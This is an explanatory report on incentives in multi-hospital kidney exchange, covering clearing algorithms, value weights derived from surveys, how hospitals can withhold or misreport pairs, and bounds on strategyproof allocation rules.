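# How participants game value-weighted allocation systems: lessons from multi-hospital kidney exchange

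## The allocator, its participants and what they can hide

In kidney exchange, or kidney paired donation, patients who each have a willing but medically incompatible living donor swap donors so that every patient in the swap gets a kidney they can accept. Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025) report in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* that around 40 percent of living donors are incompatible with their intended recipient. The transplant surgeon Felix Rapaport proposed exchange in 1986. Surgeons in South Korea performed the first swaps in 1991, Rhode Island Hospital performed the first American one in 2000, and the Netherlands opened the first national program in 2004.

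Two patients at one hospital can arrange a swap by hand, but hundreds of patients across dozens of hospitals need a clearinghouse, a central program that receives the reported cases and computes who swaps with whom. The simplest objective is to produce as many transplants as possible. Many clearinghouses also use value weights, numbers that set how much serving a given patient or making a given match counts, so that a child, for instance, comes ahead of an adult. The weights express a judgment about fairness, but the program applies them to facts reported by hospitals and patients with interests of their own. A participant who knows how the program scores a case can sometimes do better by misreporting or withholding information.

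*OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Lentine, Smith and colleagues (2026), gives the latest official count of American exchanges. (The OPTN is the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which writes the national transplant rules; the SRTR is the registry that analyzes its data.) Surgeons performed 6,419 living-donor kidney transplants in 2024, and about 1,500 of them (23.4 percent) went through exchanges. Living donations rose slightly to 6,521 in 2025, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). The National Kidney Registry, a private exchange network, reports 1,744 transplants in 2024, but it counts more broadly. The National Kidney Registry (2024) attributed its growth partly to compatible pairs seeking a closer match and to transplants arranged through patients' personal web pages. These totals are small compared with the kidney waiting list,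 which had 97,059 people on it on April 3, 2026, according to American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure United States* (2026).

### The compatibility graph

Researchers draw the pool as a compatibility graph. Each point is a pair made up of a patient and a willing but incompatible living donor. An arrow runs from pair u to pair v when u's donor could give a kidney to v's patient. If arrows run both ways, u and v can swap in a two-way cycle. In a three-way cycle, u's donor gives to v's patient, v's donor to w's patient and w's donor to u's patient. The arrows must form a cycle because a donor gives only if their own patient receives, and no pair can take part in two cycles because a donor has only one kidney to spare.

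Longer cycles allow more transplants in theory but are harder to carry out. A donor might back out once their own patient has a kidney, so hospitals generally perform all the surgeries in a cycle at the same time. Ashlagi and Roth (2011), in *Individual Rationality and Participation in Large Scale, Multi-Hospital Kidney Exchange*, point out that a cycle of k pairs then needs 2k operating rooms and surgical teams. A single illness or positive crossmatch (a laboratory result showing that the patient's antibodies would attack the donor's tissue) can cancel the whole cycle. Programs therefore cap cycle length, typically at two, three or four pairs.

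Chains avoid part of this problem. A chain starts with a non-directed donor, who offers a kidney without naming a recipient. That donor gives to the patient in one patient-donor pair, that patient's donor gives to the next patient, and so on. The last donor either gives to someone on the deceased-donor waiting list or waits as a "bridge donor" to start another segment later. Each patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one, so the surgeries can happen on different days, and if a donor backs out, no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. Chains can still break, and *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program (KPDPP)* (Leishman, Formica and colleagues, 2013) reported that the national pilot had cut the maximum number of matches in a chain segment from 20 to 4 for this reason.

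### The clearing problem

The clearinghouse has to pick a set of cycles and chains that do not overlap. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, state the task as an integer program. List every cycle and chain c within the length limits, and give each one a switch x_c, equal to 1 if the clearinghouse selects it and 0 if not. Each arrow carries a weight, and w_c is the sum of the weights of the arrows in c. Then solve

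$$\max \sum_{c} w_c\,x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c\,:\,v \in c} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v, \qquad x_c \in \{0,1\}.$$

If every weight is 1, w_c is the number of transplants in c, because each arrow stands for one transplant, and the program maximizes the total number of transplants. With only two-way cycles, this is a standard matching problem that computers solve quickly. Allowing three-way cycles makes it NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time, although integer-programming software can solve it for pools of the size that real programs have.

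### Blood types and scarcity

Who gets left out depends heavily on blood type. Type A blood carries a protein called A, type B carries one called B, AB carries both and O carries neither. A patient can accept a kidney only if their own blood has all of these proteins found in the donor's, so O donors can give to anyone, but O patients can receive only from O donors. Ashlagi and Roth give the American frequencies as 48 percent O, 34 percent A, 14 percent B and 4 percent AB.

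A pair is written with the patient's blood type first, so an O-A pair is an O patient with an A donor. An O-A pair always needs an exchange. An A-O pair usually doesn't, because the donor can give directly to the patient. It enters the pool only when the patient's antibodies rule the donor out, and Ashlagi and Roth cite an 11 percent chance of this for an unrelated patient and donor. If blood types combine at random, O-A and A-O pairs are equally common in the population, so a pool should contain about nine O-A pairs for every A-O pair.

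A pool of four pairs is enough to show the consequence.

```
O-A (1)  <-->  A-O  <-->  O-A (2)
                ^
                |
                v
             O-A (3)
```

The O donor in the middle can give to any of the three O patients, and any of the three A donors can give to the A patient. The O-A pairs cannot help one another, since an O patient cannot use an A kidney. Only one swap is possible, so two patients receive kidneys and two O-A pairs keep waiting, however good the algorithm is. Ashlagi and Roth sort all sixteen pair types by this logic.

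| Demand class | Pair types (patient-donor) | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Overdemanded | A-O, B-O, AB-O, AB-A, AB-B | Offers a scarcer type than it seeks |
| Underdemanded | O-A, O-B, O-AB, A-AB, B-AB | Seeks a scarcer type than it offers |
| Self-demanded | O-O, A-A, B-B, AB-AB | Seeks the type it offers |
| Reciprocally demanded | A-B, B-A | Each seeks what the other offers |

They also prove that in almost every large random pool, any allocation with the maximum number of transplants matches every pair outside the underdemanded class, so in their model only underdemanded pairs compete for a match.

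In the four-pair pool, three different swaps tie at two transplants. A tie-breaking weight, which the clearinghouse uses only to choose among allocations that serve the largest possible number of patients, would decide which O patient receives a kidney. Freedman and colleagues, who estimated their weights from survey answers, used them only in this way. Other programs trade the weights off against the number of transplants. The US national program does so under a points table that took effect in October 2019, set out in OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019). Every match earns 100 points, with more added for blood type, for patients who are children or have previously donated an organ, and, on a steep scale, for antibodies that make a patient hard to match. The program then prioritizes the set of exchanges with the highest total.

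If we apply those points to an example from Freedman and colleagues, they can reduce the number of transplants. The pool holds four pairs: AB-O, O-A, A-AB and O-AB. Either the first three form a three-way cycle, or the AB-O and O-AB pairs swap. On blood-type and base points alone, the cycle scores 100 + 450 + 625 = 1,175 and the swap scores 100 + 700 = 800, so the cycle is chosen. If the O-AB patient has antibodies against 98 percent of donors, the swap gains 1,250 points. It then scores 2,050 and is chosen, and the pool produces two transplants instead of three. A weight used only to break ties could not reduce the number of transplants. Whether the trade is worth making is a question of values, but it depends on a laboratory figure and a list of donors that someone else supplies.

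### Who takes part, and what each wants

Patients want a kidney that will last, and they want it soon. Their donors mostly want to help the patient they came forward for. In the early years of kidney exchange, economists concentrated on the incentives of patients and their surgeons. Ashlagi and Roth argued that as programs grew to span many hospitals, the hospital, or the director of its transplant center, became the player that matters, because it decides which patient-donor pairs to report to the clearinghouse.

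They model a hospital as caring about the number of its own patients who receive transplants. This is a reasonable simplification. Emory Healthcare (2026), for example, publicized its 591 kidney transplants in 2025 as a national record for a single program, well above the previous record of 504. But hospitals are also evaluated on other measures. SRTR's *Technical Methods for the Program-Specific Reports* covers time to transplant, acceptance of offered organs, and graft and patient survival. A center concerned about its survival figures has a reason to be selective that a count of transplants doesn't capture.

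Hospitals can arrange many more transplants by pooling their patient-donor pairs. In simulations by Ashlagi and Roth, pooling two hospitals with about 11 pairs each allowed roughly 50 percent more transplants than the two working separately, and pooling 22 such hospitals allowed almost 300 percent more. But each hospital can also run an internal exchange among its own pairs and enroll in more than one exchange program at once.

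Organ procurement organizations recover organs from deceased donors and offer them to hospitals in an order that a computer calculates from patients' priority. They take no part in swaps between patients with living donors, but they face the same kind of allocator and also track their performance numbers. 96.3 KKLZ's *Nevada Donor Network Records 795 Organ Transplants in 2025* (2026) describes one such organization announcing its transplant total together with its "Tier 1A" status.

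Public bodies set the rules. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the OPTN. According to HRSA's *Policies*, the OPTN's policies govern all member transplant hospitals, procurement organizations and tissue-typing laboratories. The rule-makers want both many transplants and a fair chance for hard-to-match patients, and the OPTN cited fairness to these patients as its reason for revising the points table. The rule-makers depend on the hospitals they regulate for data.

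### Why money cannot align them

In most markets, a designer would resolve these conflicts with payments. Paying a hospital what its A-O pair is worth to O patients elsewhere would remove its reason to withhold the pair. The United States Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023) forbids such payments. Anyone who knowingly transfers a human organ for "valuable consideration" risks a fine of up to $50,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

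A swap trades one kidney for another, so its legality also had to be settled. The Department of Justice's *Legality of Alternative Organ Donation Practices Under 42 U.S.C. § 274e* concluded that paired donation does not violate the ban on organ sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Living Organ Donation and Valuable Consideration* explains that Congress wrote an explicit exemption into the statute through the Charlie W. Norwood Living Organ Donation Act. The law permits barter, so a clearinghouse can give a hospital transplants or priority for its patients in return for a pair, but not cash. Public insurers can still change what they pay hospitals for care, since that money buys medical services rather than kidneys. Medicare, for example, runs a payment model meant to increase access to transplants, which a final rule in the Federal Register revised for the year beginning July 1, 2026.

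### Four ways to respond

Withholding means leaving a real pair, donor or compatibility out of the report. Typically, a hospital keeps two pairs that can swap with each other, does the surgeries itself, and sends the clearinghouse only the patients it cannot match internally. Ashlagi and Roth wrote in 2011 that this was already observable. Weights can add less obvious reasons to withhold. Under the OPTN table, a patient with several donors gets the blood-type points of the donor who qualifies for the fewest. An O patient with an A donor gets 250 points. Registering a B donor as well opens up more possible matches but cuts the points for each match to 100.

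Misreporting means giving false information about a case, or altering the case, to raise its score. Misreported blood tests were an early worry in kidney exchange, but Ashlagi and Roth think standardized and sometimes centralized testing has largely solved the problem. Misreporting is a greater worry where priority depends on something a doctor chooses, such as a treatment.

A participant can also report honestly and then refuse or bypass the allocator's decision. OPTN rules let patients and donors turn down a match, and Leishman and colleagues found that most matches in the national pilot ended before any transplant. For deceased donors, Lentine and colleagues describe a growing concern about "allocation out of OPTN sequence", in which a kidney goes to someone other than the next patient on the computed list.

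Finally, participants can try to influence the weights. The OPTN's points went through a kidney committee, a round of public comment in August 2015 and a board vote that December. These steps are ordinary and legitimate, and each gives interested parties a chance to argue for points that favor their own patients.

### Terms for judging a rule

Four technical terms describe how well an allocation rule resists this behavior. In all of them, a hospital's payoff is the number of its patients that the clearinghouse matches plus the number that the hospital can then match internally from those left over.

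An allocation is *individually rational* if it gives each hospital at least as many transplants as that hospital could arrange alone. Suppose hospital a has two pairs that can swap with each other, and one of them could instead join a three-way cycle with two pairs from hospital b. The cycle yields three transplants, but hospital a gets only one instead of the two it could arrange alone, so an allocation consisting of this cycle is not individually rational.

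The *approximation ratio* of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the best possible total to the total the rule achieves, so 1 is perfect. In this example, a rule that protects hospital a makes two transplants where three were possible, so its ratio is at least 1.5.

A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can ever gain by reporting less than the full truth, whatever the others do. A clearinghouse that arranged only the largest possible set of internal exchanges at each hospital would be strategyproof, since hiding a pair could never help, but it would miss every possible transplant between hospitals. Other rules can do better, but none can be individually rational, strategyproof and always free of waste.

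An *approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium* is a weaker requirement. Each hospital knows its own pairs but only the probabilities of what the others have. Full reporting is an ε-Bayes-Nash equilibrium if no hospital that expects the others to report fully can gain more than ε expected transplants by doing something else. If hiding pairs could never gain a hospital more than a tenth of a transplant on average, full reporting would meet the definition with ε = 0.1.

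## How value weights are set and whom they help

In most working exchanges, a committee chooses the value weights through a process that Freedman and colleagues call often opaque and ad hoc. They tried instead to derive weights from the moral judgments of ordinary people, using survey answers collected between fall 2016 and summer 2017. They presented the weights as a proof of concept and advised against using them in a real exchange. Their work is still the natural starting point because they turned the survey answers into a working algorithm and simulated who gains and who loses.

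### From survey answers to scores

To decide which facts about a patient should count, Freedman and colleagues first surveyed 100 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person named four attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants listed age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. They listed health habits under a patient's control, such as diet and drug use, 53 and 5 times, and general health problems unrelated to kidney disease 44 and 9 times. Only 18 responses favored considering dependents and 9 criminal record, so the researchers kept just the top three attributes. Age led partly because the instructions had used it as an example.

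Each attribute then had two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values combine into eight patient profiles, which make 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people considered all 28 pairs and chose which patient in each should receive the only available kidney, making 8,092 choices in total.

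Freedman and colleagues turned the choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every profile i has a positive score p_i, and the probability that a randomly chosen respondent prefers profile i to profile j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Software then finds the scores that best fit the observed choices. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the top profile's score can be set to 1.

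| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

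Putting the top two scores into the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.236), so the model predicts that 81 percent of respondents would favor the patient without cancer. That figure describes how widely people agree. As Freedman and colleagues also point out, it doesn't mean that saving this patient is worth four times as much as saving the other.

### Breaking ties or giving up transplants

The respondents compared only one patient with another, so they never said whether two patients with a high-ranking profile should come before three with a lower-ranking one. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only as tie-breaking weights in a two-step program.

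The program first solves the clearing problem with every weight equal to 1 and records the largest possible number of transplants, Q. It then solves the problem again with the scores as weights, under an extra constraint that protects Q:

$$\max \sum_{c} \Big[\sum_{(u,v) \in c} w_{\text{type}(v)}\Big] x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c\,:\,v \in c} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every } v, \qquad \sum_{c} |c|\,x_c \ge Q, \qquad x_c \in \{0,1\}.$$

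Here |c| is the number of transplants in cycle c, and w_type(v) is the score of the patient who receives a kidney from pair u's donor.

In the earlier pool of one A-O pair and three O-A pairs, only one O patient can receive a kidney. Suppose all three O patients are 30 years old. The first is a rare drinker without cancer (score 1.000), the second a frequent drinker without cancer (0.103) and the third a frequent drinker with cancer (0.036). In the first step, two transplants are possible, through any of three swaps. The second step selects the swap that includes the first O patient. The A patient receives a kidney in every case, so their score makes no difference.

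Other programs drop the constraint and maximize total value, so the numbers become trade-off weights. These weights can reduce the number of transplants, as in the AB-O pool, where the OPTN points could favor a two-way swap over a three-way cycle.

Trade-off weights don't always reduce the number of transplants. In *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation*, Gentry, Mankowski and colleagues (2017) studied exchanges limited to two-way swaps. They showed that if each patient has a positive weight, the allocation with the highest total value also has the most transplants possible. Whenever an allocation has fewer, the graph of possible swaps contains a path that starts and ends at unmatched pairs and alternates between unselected and selected swaps. Replacing the selected swaps on this path with the unselected ones keeps every matched pair matched and adds the two pairs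 at the ends. This raises the total value, so the original allocation could not have had the highest value. The argument fails for three-way cycles, as the AB-O example shows.

Assigning weights to individual matches can reduce the number of transplants even when only two-way swaps are allowed. Clearinghouses need such weights to account for travel distance or how closely a donor's tissue resembles a patient's. Suppose four pairs are in a row and each can swap only with its neighbors. If the middle swap is worth 10 and the two outer swaps are worth 4 each, the program picks the middle one and performs two transplants instead of the possible four. With positive weights, the program always achieves at least half the maximum number of transplants, because each selected swap blocks at most two others. A designer can avoid the loss by keeping the weights close together. If a pool allows at most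 m swaps, and every weight is at least 1 but less than m/(m − 1), then m − 1 swaps are always worth less than m swaps. Gentry and colleagues propose match weights with a similar guarantee.

Real exchanges use both approaches. Many optimize a list of objectives in strict order, as Barkel and colleagues describe, keeping the best value reached on each objective as they move to the next. Where the number of transplants comes first, the later objectives only break ties. The lists differ greatly between countries.

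The US national program's 2019 points are trade-off weights, some of them very large. Under the OPTN table, a patient whose antibodies rule out practically every donor adds 2,000 points, equal to the base points of twenty matches. An "orphan" patient, whose own donor has already given a kidney but who never received one in return, adds 1,000,000 points, which in practice gives that patient absolute priority. The table also gives a match 75 points if the same hospital registered both the donor and the recipient, up from 25 before the revision.

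### Who gains in the simulations

Freedman and colleagues tested their tie-breaking weights on a simulated exchange. Pairs arrived and left each day, the algorithm ran daily, and each proposed match went ahead with probability 0.5, since many real matches fall through. They ran 20 five-year simulations with both the weighted and the unweighted algorithm.

About 62 percent of pairs found a match with or without weights. Weights could have changed this total, because choosing different patients now changes who remains in the pool for later matches. Every profile had roughly the same chance without weights, but with them the algorithm matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Match rates changed almost entirely among underdemanded pairs, such as O patients with A donors. Pairs in the other blood-type classes found matches at about the same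 high rates under both algorithms.

Freedman and colleagues also tested weights that kept the order of the profiles but fell in equal steps from 1.000 at the top to 0.993 at the bottom. The results barely changed. When two patients compete for one place, the one with the higher weight gets it, however small the difference. The size of the difference matters only when a tie involves combinations of patients. On the original weights, one patient with the top profile plus one with the bottom profile beats two young rare drinkers with cancer, by 1.003 to 0.472. On the evenly spaced weights, the first pair loses, 1.993 to 1.998. Such cases were evidently too rare to affect the totals much.

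### What a false profile would be worth

The gap in match rates between two profiles also estimates how much a patient could gain by being misreported as the other profile, provided everyone else reports honestly. In the pool with three O patients, the frequent drinker without cancer loses to the rare drinker every time. If the hospital recorded the frequent drinker as a rare one, both would have a weight of 1.000, and a random tiebreak would give each an even chance. The number of transplants would stay at two, so the honestly reported patient would lose as much as the misreported one gained.

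Blood type largely determines who is tempted to game the system. An O patient with an A donor has a lot to gain from a better profile, while an A patient with an O donor has little to gain because such pairs are easy to match anyway. The reward for gaming is therefore largest for patients with the poorest prospects, and for the hospitals that treat many of them.

Moving tie-breaking weights closer together, say to 0.999 and 1.000, does almost nothing to weaken the incentive to game the system, because the order of the profiles decides nearly every case. To weaken it, a designer would have to merge profiles into fewer ranks or introduce some randomness. With trade-off weights, the size of a bonus matters because a smaller bonus changes fewer allocations.

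Freedman and colleagues assumed honest reports throughout. Their simulator gave each patient a profile and the algorithm read the true one. In a real exchange somebody has to supply these facts, and the three attributes differ greatly in how easily anyone could check them:

- Age is the easiest, since official documents establish it.
- Cancer leaves medical records, but the favored value is the absence of disease. A patient gains by leaving a diagnosis out, which is harder to catch than a false claim.
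- Drinking before diagnosis is the hardest. It depends largely on what patients say about their own past, and a blood test today can't show how much someone drank years ago.

Drinking also carries a heavy weight. Changing one trait of the top profile lowers its score to 0.236 for cancer, 0.103 for frequent drinking and 0.070 for being 70. A 70-year-old frequent drinker without cancer who passes as a rare drinker moves from seventh place to fourth. Respondents thus gave more weight to drinking, which is the hardest of these traits to verify, than to cancer, which is documented.

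The excluded attributes also vary in how easily they can be checked. Courts keep criminal records, and documents can usually establish whether a patient has children. Life expectancy is a doctor's estimate, and "societal contribution" and "attitude" have no agreed measure. The OPTN table relies mostly on facts that are easier to check, such as blood types, antibody tests, dates of registration and previous organ donations, and the OPTN can require hospitals to document what they enter.

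### How stable the values are

Pooling everyone's answers into one set of scores hides disagreement. By the formula, about one respondent in five would choose the young rare drinker with cancer over the one without, yet a program with fixed scores always breaks that tie the same way. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same survey data to estimate a whole distribution of preferences. In her model the value of giving a kidney to patient v is

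$$U(v) = X_v^{\top}\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \beta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma),$$

where X_v records the patient's three attributes as zeros and ones, β holds the importance of each attribute, and ε is random error. Whenever a pair joins the pool, the program draws a new β and uses it to value the possible donations from that pair's donor. It still uses these values only to break ties.

Freedman measured success by the average position of the chosen recipients in the sampled preference orders, where 1 is best and 8 is worst. Sampling achieved a median of 3.24, fixed scores 3.66 and equal weights 4.06, and all three matched about 62 percent of patients. This measure favors sampling because it is based on the same preferences that the sampling program uses to choose recipients. The match rates for each profile are more useful for understanding incentives. With fixed scores, patients with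 the top profile almost always found a match. Sampling produced rates between those of fixed scores and equal weights, so the gap between profiles was narrower than with fixed scores. That should also reduce the gain from reporting a false profile, although Freedman did not study misreporting.

People also answer the same question differently at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave participants the same kidney dilemmas in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 percent of the time in controversial cases, and almost never in cases where nearly everyone agreed. Their answers changed most when their estimated scores for the two patients were close.

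In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a similar range, 6 to 20 percent, among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Some participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They might have been tired, or they might have worked out what they really thought. Their choices alone don't show which, so a designer can't be sure whether to follow the earlier or later answers.

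A repeat survey would affect an exchange that breaks ties by rank only if it reordered the profiles. The top and bottom profiles would probably keep their places, because the top one won 94 percent of its comparisons and the bottom one won 6 percent. Averaging over hundreds of people should also cancel much of the individual noise. Profiles with similar scores are more likely to switch places, which could change who receives a kidney.

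A weighted sum may also be the wrong way to represent people's values. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) found that in 20 interviews, half the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they believed the danger of dying on dialysis became serious. A few would give contested attributes little or no weight, or use them only to break ties.

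Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn a person's decision rules. It first transforms each attribute as that person seems to, for instance by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then combines the results with a fixed rule such as Bradley-Terry. It predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models. But a more faithful model can create a stronger incentive to misreport. A childless patient who falsely claims one dependent gains only a little priority if each dependent adds a little, but gets the full bonus if only "none" or "some" counts.

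*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) has since extended preference elicitation to heart transplants. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues tested whether language models share the public's judgments, using the original eight profiles and 28 comparisons on models that are now at least a year old. The models agreed with the human respondents on the top two and bottom two profiles. Among the middle four, many models ranked light drinking above youth, whereas people had put age first. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, far less often than people did.

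Training on 3,960 human decisions from a related survey brought the models closer to people's choices. The best model went from predicting 58 percent of decisions correctly to 77 percent, about as good as a simple decision tree. Without this training, some models put drinking first, and an exchange that used their ranking would give the most weight to the attribute that is hardest to check.

The respondents in these surveys had no stake in the result. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a real exchange consult patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff. These groups know far more about transplantation but might answer in their own interest.

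## Withholding when every transplant counts the same

Value weights can give hospitals extra reasons to hide pairs, but hospitals have a reason even without them. Suppose every transplant counts as 1 and the clearinghouse maximizes only the total number of transplants. Each hospital still cares about its own patients and can carry out internal exchanges by itself. Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver, economists who had helped to organize early American exchanges, showed in unpublished notes from 2007 that these conditions are enough to make some hospitals better off hiding pairs.

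### Seven pairs at two hospitals

The example has seven pairs, v1 to v7, in a row, and each pair can swap only with its neighbors. Hospital A owns v1, v4, v5 and v6. Hospital B owns v2, v3 and v7.

```
v1 --- v2 --- v3 --- v4 --- v5 --- v6 --- v7
A      B      B      A      A      A      B
```

Each swap uses two of the seven pairs, so at least one pair always goes without a transplant. The maximum is three swaps, or six transplants, and there are four ways to reach it.

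| Swaps selected | Pair left out | Transplants at A | Transplants at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2-v3, v4-v5, v6-v7 | v1 (A) | 3 | 3 |
| v1-v2, v3-v4, v6-v7 | v5 (A) | 3 | 3 |
| v1-v2, v4-v5, v6-v7 | v3 (B) | 4 | 2 |
| v1-v2, v3-v4, v5-v6 | v7 (B) | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the clearinghouse leaves out one of hospital A's pairs, so that A gets three transplants. Hospital A could hide v5 and v6 and swap them internally. The clearinghouse would then see only v1, v2, v3, v4 and v7. The only way to make two swaps among these is v1-v2 and v3-v4, which serves both of A's reported pairs and, with the internal swap, gives A four transplants.

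If the clearinghouse leaves out one of hospital B's pairs, B gets two transplants and can gain in the same way, by hiding v2 and v3 and swapping them internally. The largest allocation among the other five pairs then matches v4 with v5 and v6 with v7. Since v7 is B's remaining pair, B gets three transplants in total.

Whichever pair the clearinghouse leaves out, that pair's hospital does better by hiding two of its other pairs. So no rule that always makes the most matches is strategyproof. Choosing randomly among the four allocations doesn't help. The two hospitals' expected totals still add up to six, so A expects fewer than four transplants or B expects fewer than three. A hospital that expects fewer can secure its full number by hiding pairs while the other reports fully.

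Barkel and colleagues credit Sönmez and Ünver with showing that no strategyproof rule can guarantee even Pareto optimality, a weaker kind of efficiency that requires only that no hospital could be made better off without making another worse off.

If only one hospital hides pairs in this example, the total stays at six and a transplant moves from one hospital to the other. If both hide pairs, the clearinghouse would see only v1, v4 and v7, which can't swap with each other, and the hospitals would perform four transplants instead of six.

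### The price of a strategyproof rule

A designer could accept fewer transplants in return for honest reports, but the same seven pairs show that there is a limit to how small that loss can be.

Take a strategyproof rule with no random element. When both hospitals report everything, either A gets at most three transplants or B gets at most two. Suppose it is A. If A hides v5 and v6, the clearinghouse can make only one of the two possible swaps among the remaining pairs, because making both would bring A's total to four and reward it for hiding. The clearinghouse cannot tell whether A is hiding v5 and v6 or never had them, so it must also make only one swap when A has honestly reported the only two pairs it owns. In that case, two transplants take place where four were possible. The argument for B is similar. Such a rule can therefore guarantee no more than half of the largest possible total.

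Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *Mix and Match*, found a deterministic rule that reaches this limit for two hospitals. They conjectured that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the largest total for three or more hospitals.

Randomized rules can do better, but the published limits differ. Ashlagi and Roth put the limit at 7/8 of the largest total. Ashlagi, Kash and colleagues (2010) stated an approximation ratio of 4/3, or a limit of 3/4, in *Mix and Match*, an earlier conference version of the 2015 article. Both figures come from the seven-pair example, so we can check them.

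If both hospitals report everything, their expected totals add up to at most six. Either A expects at most 3.5 transplants or B expects at most 2.5. Suppose A expects 3.5. By hiding v5 and v6 it gets two transplants for certain, so honest reporting is safe only if the clearinghouse then serves, on average, at most 1.5 of A's two reported pairs. The rule can meet this condition by making both swaps (v1-v2 and v3-v4) with probability 3/4 and making only the v2-v3 swap otherwise. The expected number of swaps is

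$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{7}{4},$$

which is 7/8 of the two that were possible.

The 2010 proof incorrectly put the maximum at 1.5 swaps. That figure would be right if the single swap always included one of A's pairs, because the rule could then make both swaps only half the time. However, the v2-v3 swap takes place entirely within hospital B, so it adds two transplants without giving A anything for hiding its pairs. The 2015 article corrected the ratio to 8/7 (7/8 when inverted) and noted the earlier error. *Low-Risk Mechanisms for the Kidney Exchange Game* (2015) and *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) both use the corrected limit.

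The example yields a limit of 5/6, slightly tighter than the published 7/8. If B expects 2.5 transplants and hides v2 and v3, the clearinghouse can serve v7 at most half the time. Making both possible swaps would serve v7, so the expected number of swaps is at most 1.5. B's case is more restrictive than A's, so a rule can do better by dividing the shortfall unevenly. Suppose A expects 10/3 transplants and B expects 8/3. Whichever hospital hides its two pairs, the rule can then make both remaining swaps with probability 2/3, for an average of 5/3 swaps out of two. Any other division makes one of the two cases worse, so no randomized strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 5/6 of the largest total. This is consistent with the published limit and confirms that the example cannot support a limit of 3/4.

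These are upper limits, and nobody has found a rule that reaches them. The best guarantee so far that holds for any number of hospitals is one half, from a randomized rule by Ashlagi and colleagues.

### Guaranteeing hospitals what they could do alone

Individual rationality is a weaker requirement than strategyproofness. A strategyproof rule is always individually rational, because a hospital can't gain under such a rule by hiding pairs, even all of them.

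With two-way swaps, individual rationality does not reduce the total number of transplants. The clearinghouse can start with the largest set of internal swaps at each hospital, then use the alternating paths described earlier to increase the total while keeping every matched pair matched. When no such path remains, the total is as large as possible, and every hospital has at least as many transplants as it started with.

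In the seven-pair example, the clearinghouse might start with v2-v3 at hospital B and v5-v6 at hospital A. It can then use the path from v1 to v4 to replace v2-v3 with v1-v2 and v3-v4, for a total of six transplants. Hospital B gets two, as many as it could arrange alone, but it could get three by hiding v2 and v3. Individual rationality therefore gives a hospital a reason to join the exchange, but not always a reason to report every pair.

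The clearinghouse has to promise each hospital a number of transplants, not the internal swaps themselves. In a row of four pairs where v2 and v3 belong to one hospital, guaranteeing their swap leaves v1 and v4 unmatched and halves the number of transplants. In simulations by Ashlagi and colleagues, a rule that always carries out as many internal swaps as possible at each hospital produced 1 to 5 percent fewer transplants than the maximum possible.

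With longer cycles, individual rationality can reduce the total number of transplants. Suppose a hospital has three pairs that form an internal three-way cycle, and two of them could each join a different three-way cycle with pairs from elsewhere. The two outside cycles produce six transplants, but the hospital gets only two of them and could have had three on its own. The only individually rational choice is the internal cycle, which produces three transplants, half as many as the outside cycles.

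Ashlagi and Roth proved that this is the worst case for three-way cycles and worked out the general formula. Let k be the maximum cycle length, and take an individually rational allocation that cannot serve any more pairs without dropping someone. Consider one of its exchanges, with l pairs. At most l − 1 of those pairs could have joined separate cycles of k pairs each. If all l could have done so, the clearinghouse could have served all of them and others too, and the allocation would not have been complete. So l transplants take the place of at most (l − 1)k, and the fraction achieved is at least

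$$\frac{l}{(l-1)\,k} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k-1}.$$

The fraction is smallest when l = k. The guarantee is one half for three-way cycles and one third for four-way cycles.

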